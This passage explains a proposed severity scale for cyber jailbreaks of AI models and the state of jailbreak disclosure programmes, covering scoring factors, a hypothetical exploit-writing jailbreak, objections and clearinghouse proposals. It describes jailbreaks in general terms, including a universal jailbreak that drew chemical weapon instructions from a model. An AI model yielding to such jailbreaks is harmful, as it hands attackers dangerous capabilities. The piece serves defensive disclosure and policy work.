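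Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one before. Raters score a jailbreak on four factors:

| Factor | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
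| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much the answer helps somebody skilled in cyberattacks, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill the attacker needs in prompting AI models.

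A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the rater adds the four scores, and the total sets a minimum level. According to Anthropic, raters can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if nobody can fix it soon, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with another known jailbreak.

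Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed publicly in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have rated highly, but today it would rate CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two more of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a database attack of the sort found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

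### Rating a hypothetical jailbreak

Suppose a tester gets Fable to write exploits for several kinds of flaw in web software, and about one in three works. Weaker models can write only the simplest of these exploits. The tester took several months to find the technique, and only Anthropic knows about it.

The capability gain is clearly above zero. An attacker can run each exploit to see whether it works, so the failed ones don't lower the score as they would if it took an expert to pick out the good ones. Breadth is moderate, since the technique covers several kinds of flaw but doesn't help with later stages of an attack, such as spreading through a network. Ease of weaponisation is fairly high, because anyone who has the technique needs only a few tries. Discoverability is zero. The overall rating would probably be medium or high (CJS-2 or CJS-3).

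If the tester then posts the technique online, discoverability goes from zero to the maximum and the jailbreak could move up a level, even though neither the model nor the filter has changed. If someone releases an open-weight model that writes the same exploits, the capability gain falls to zero and the jailbreak becomes CJS-0. A provider therefore has to re-rate old jailbreaks whenever a technique leaks or a new model appears.

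Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how fast to act. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### Objections to the scale

Adding the scores can hide large differences in risk. A secret, narrow jailbreak that scores 4, the maximum, on capability and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on everything, but the first could be far more dangerous if a malicious user had it. Raters can raise its level, but they don't have to.

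The rule for zero capability gain is sensible for ordinary findings, but it is also convenient for the company that wrote it. If Anthropic is right that every model it tested could reproduce the Amazon results, the jailbreak that took Fable offline would be rated CJS-0. The rule could also delay fixes when two companies' models share a weakness, because each company could count the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool and rate the weakness at zero.

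Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the jailbreak scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years US government agencies used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has now replaced that policy with a method that considers such factors. The jailbreak scale has a similar gap, since the same jailbreak is much more dangerous on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot. *Resilient Cyber* also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer that an independent body take over the work, such as OWASP, a nonprofit for software security. The article's author helped found OWASP's own scoring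 project for AI, but the concern is still reasonable.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other companies to join. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If a company overrules the expert, its leaders should have to sign off on the decision and count it in published statistics.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an alternative score, from 0 to 10, that accounts for how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects. Anthropic's four factors leave this out, though it matters a great deal in deciding whom to tell.

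### Reporting a jailbreak that works on several companies' models

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may have no good way to report it to all of them. FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, has found universal jailbreaks in models from every frontier developer, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may fear liability, because a record of the report could help somebody prove negligence.

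Where programmes do exist, their terms vary by subject:

| | Anthropic, weapons bounty | OpenAI, weapons bounty | Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Secrecy agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Telling other companies | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Publishing | Only with consent | Only with consent | After agreeing on the timing |

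The cyber programme is clearly the best of these for a jailbreak that affects several companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic opened it after the export-control order, when the company badly needed to show that it handled reports well. Openness is harder to justify for weapons, because a published jailbreak could do serious damage before every affected company has fixed it. But the secrecy agreements go further than that risk requires. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but be free to tell governments and other affected companies about the jailbreak. Under their proposal, researchers could also describe the work in general terms once there is a fix or a set period has passed.

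Researchers also take a legal risk. Looking for harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies, and promises not to sue people who report security flaws often don't cover jailbreaks. The September issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) mentions a clause to reform Britain's Computer Misuse Act and four renewals under section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts getting around technical locks. Changes like these may protect some researchers from legal action, but a company could still ban their accounts. A provider can solve that problem by registering researchers and promising in writing not to punish honest testing.

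### What companies and governments share

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged an agreement that lets Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other members share information about weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to publish how much they use the agreement. They also suggest sharing data for training filters, which would help companies block known attacks quickly. But filters trained on shared data tend to miss the same things, so each company should keep some data private.

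Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let it test the repaired safeguards, and send it threat reports before publication. It has also promised the government early access to some new models and their safeguards. These promises go further than ordinary bug reporting, but they involve only one company and one government, so another company with the same weakness may not be told about it.

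The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for software since 1988. It takes reports of flaws, tells every affected company and arranges a publication date. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though it depends on AI companies taking part. The White House launched its own clearinghouse that month, which Moussouris says coordinates scans and repairs for open-source software and critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to fix flaws in software, not in the filters on AI models.

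Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks that rates each report, tells all affected companies at once and gives them a limited time to fix the problem. The time limit would be hard to set. If five companies each have an independent 80% chance of fixing a jailbreak within 30 days, there is only about a one-in-three chance that all five will be ready. Publishing on day 30 would therefore usually expose at least one company, while waiting for the slowest would let a single company delay publication indefinitely. On day 30, the clearinghouse could publish a general description of the jailbreak and name the companies that had fixed it, but withhold the prompt until the others had fixed it too.
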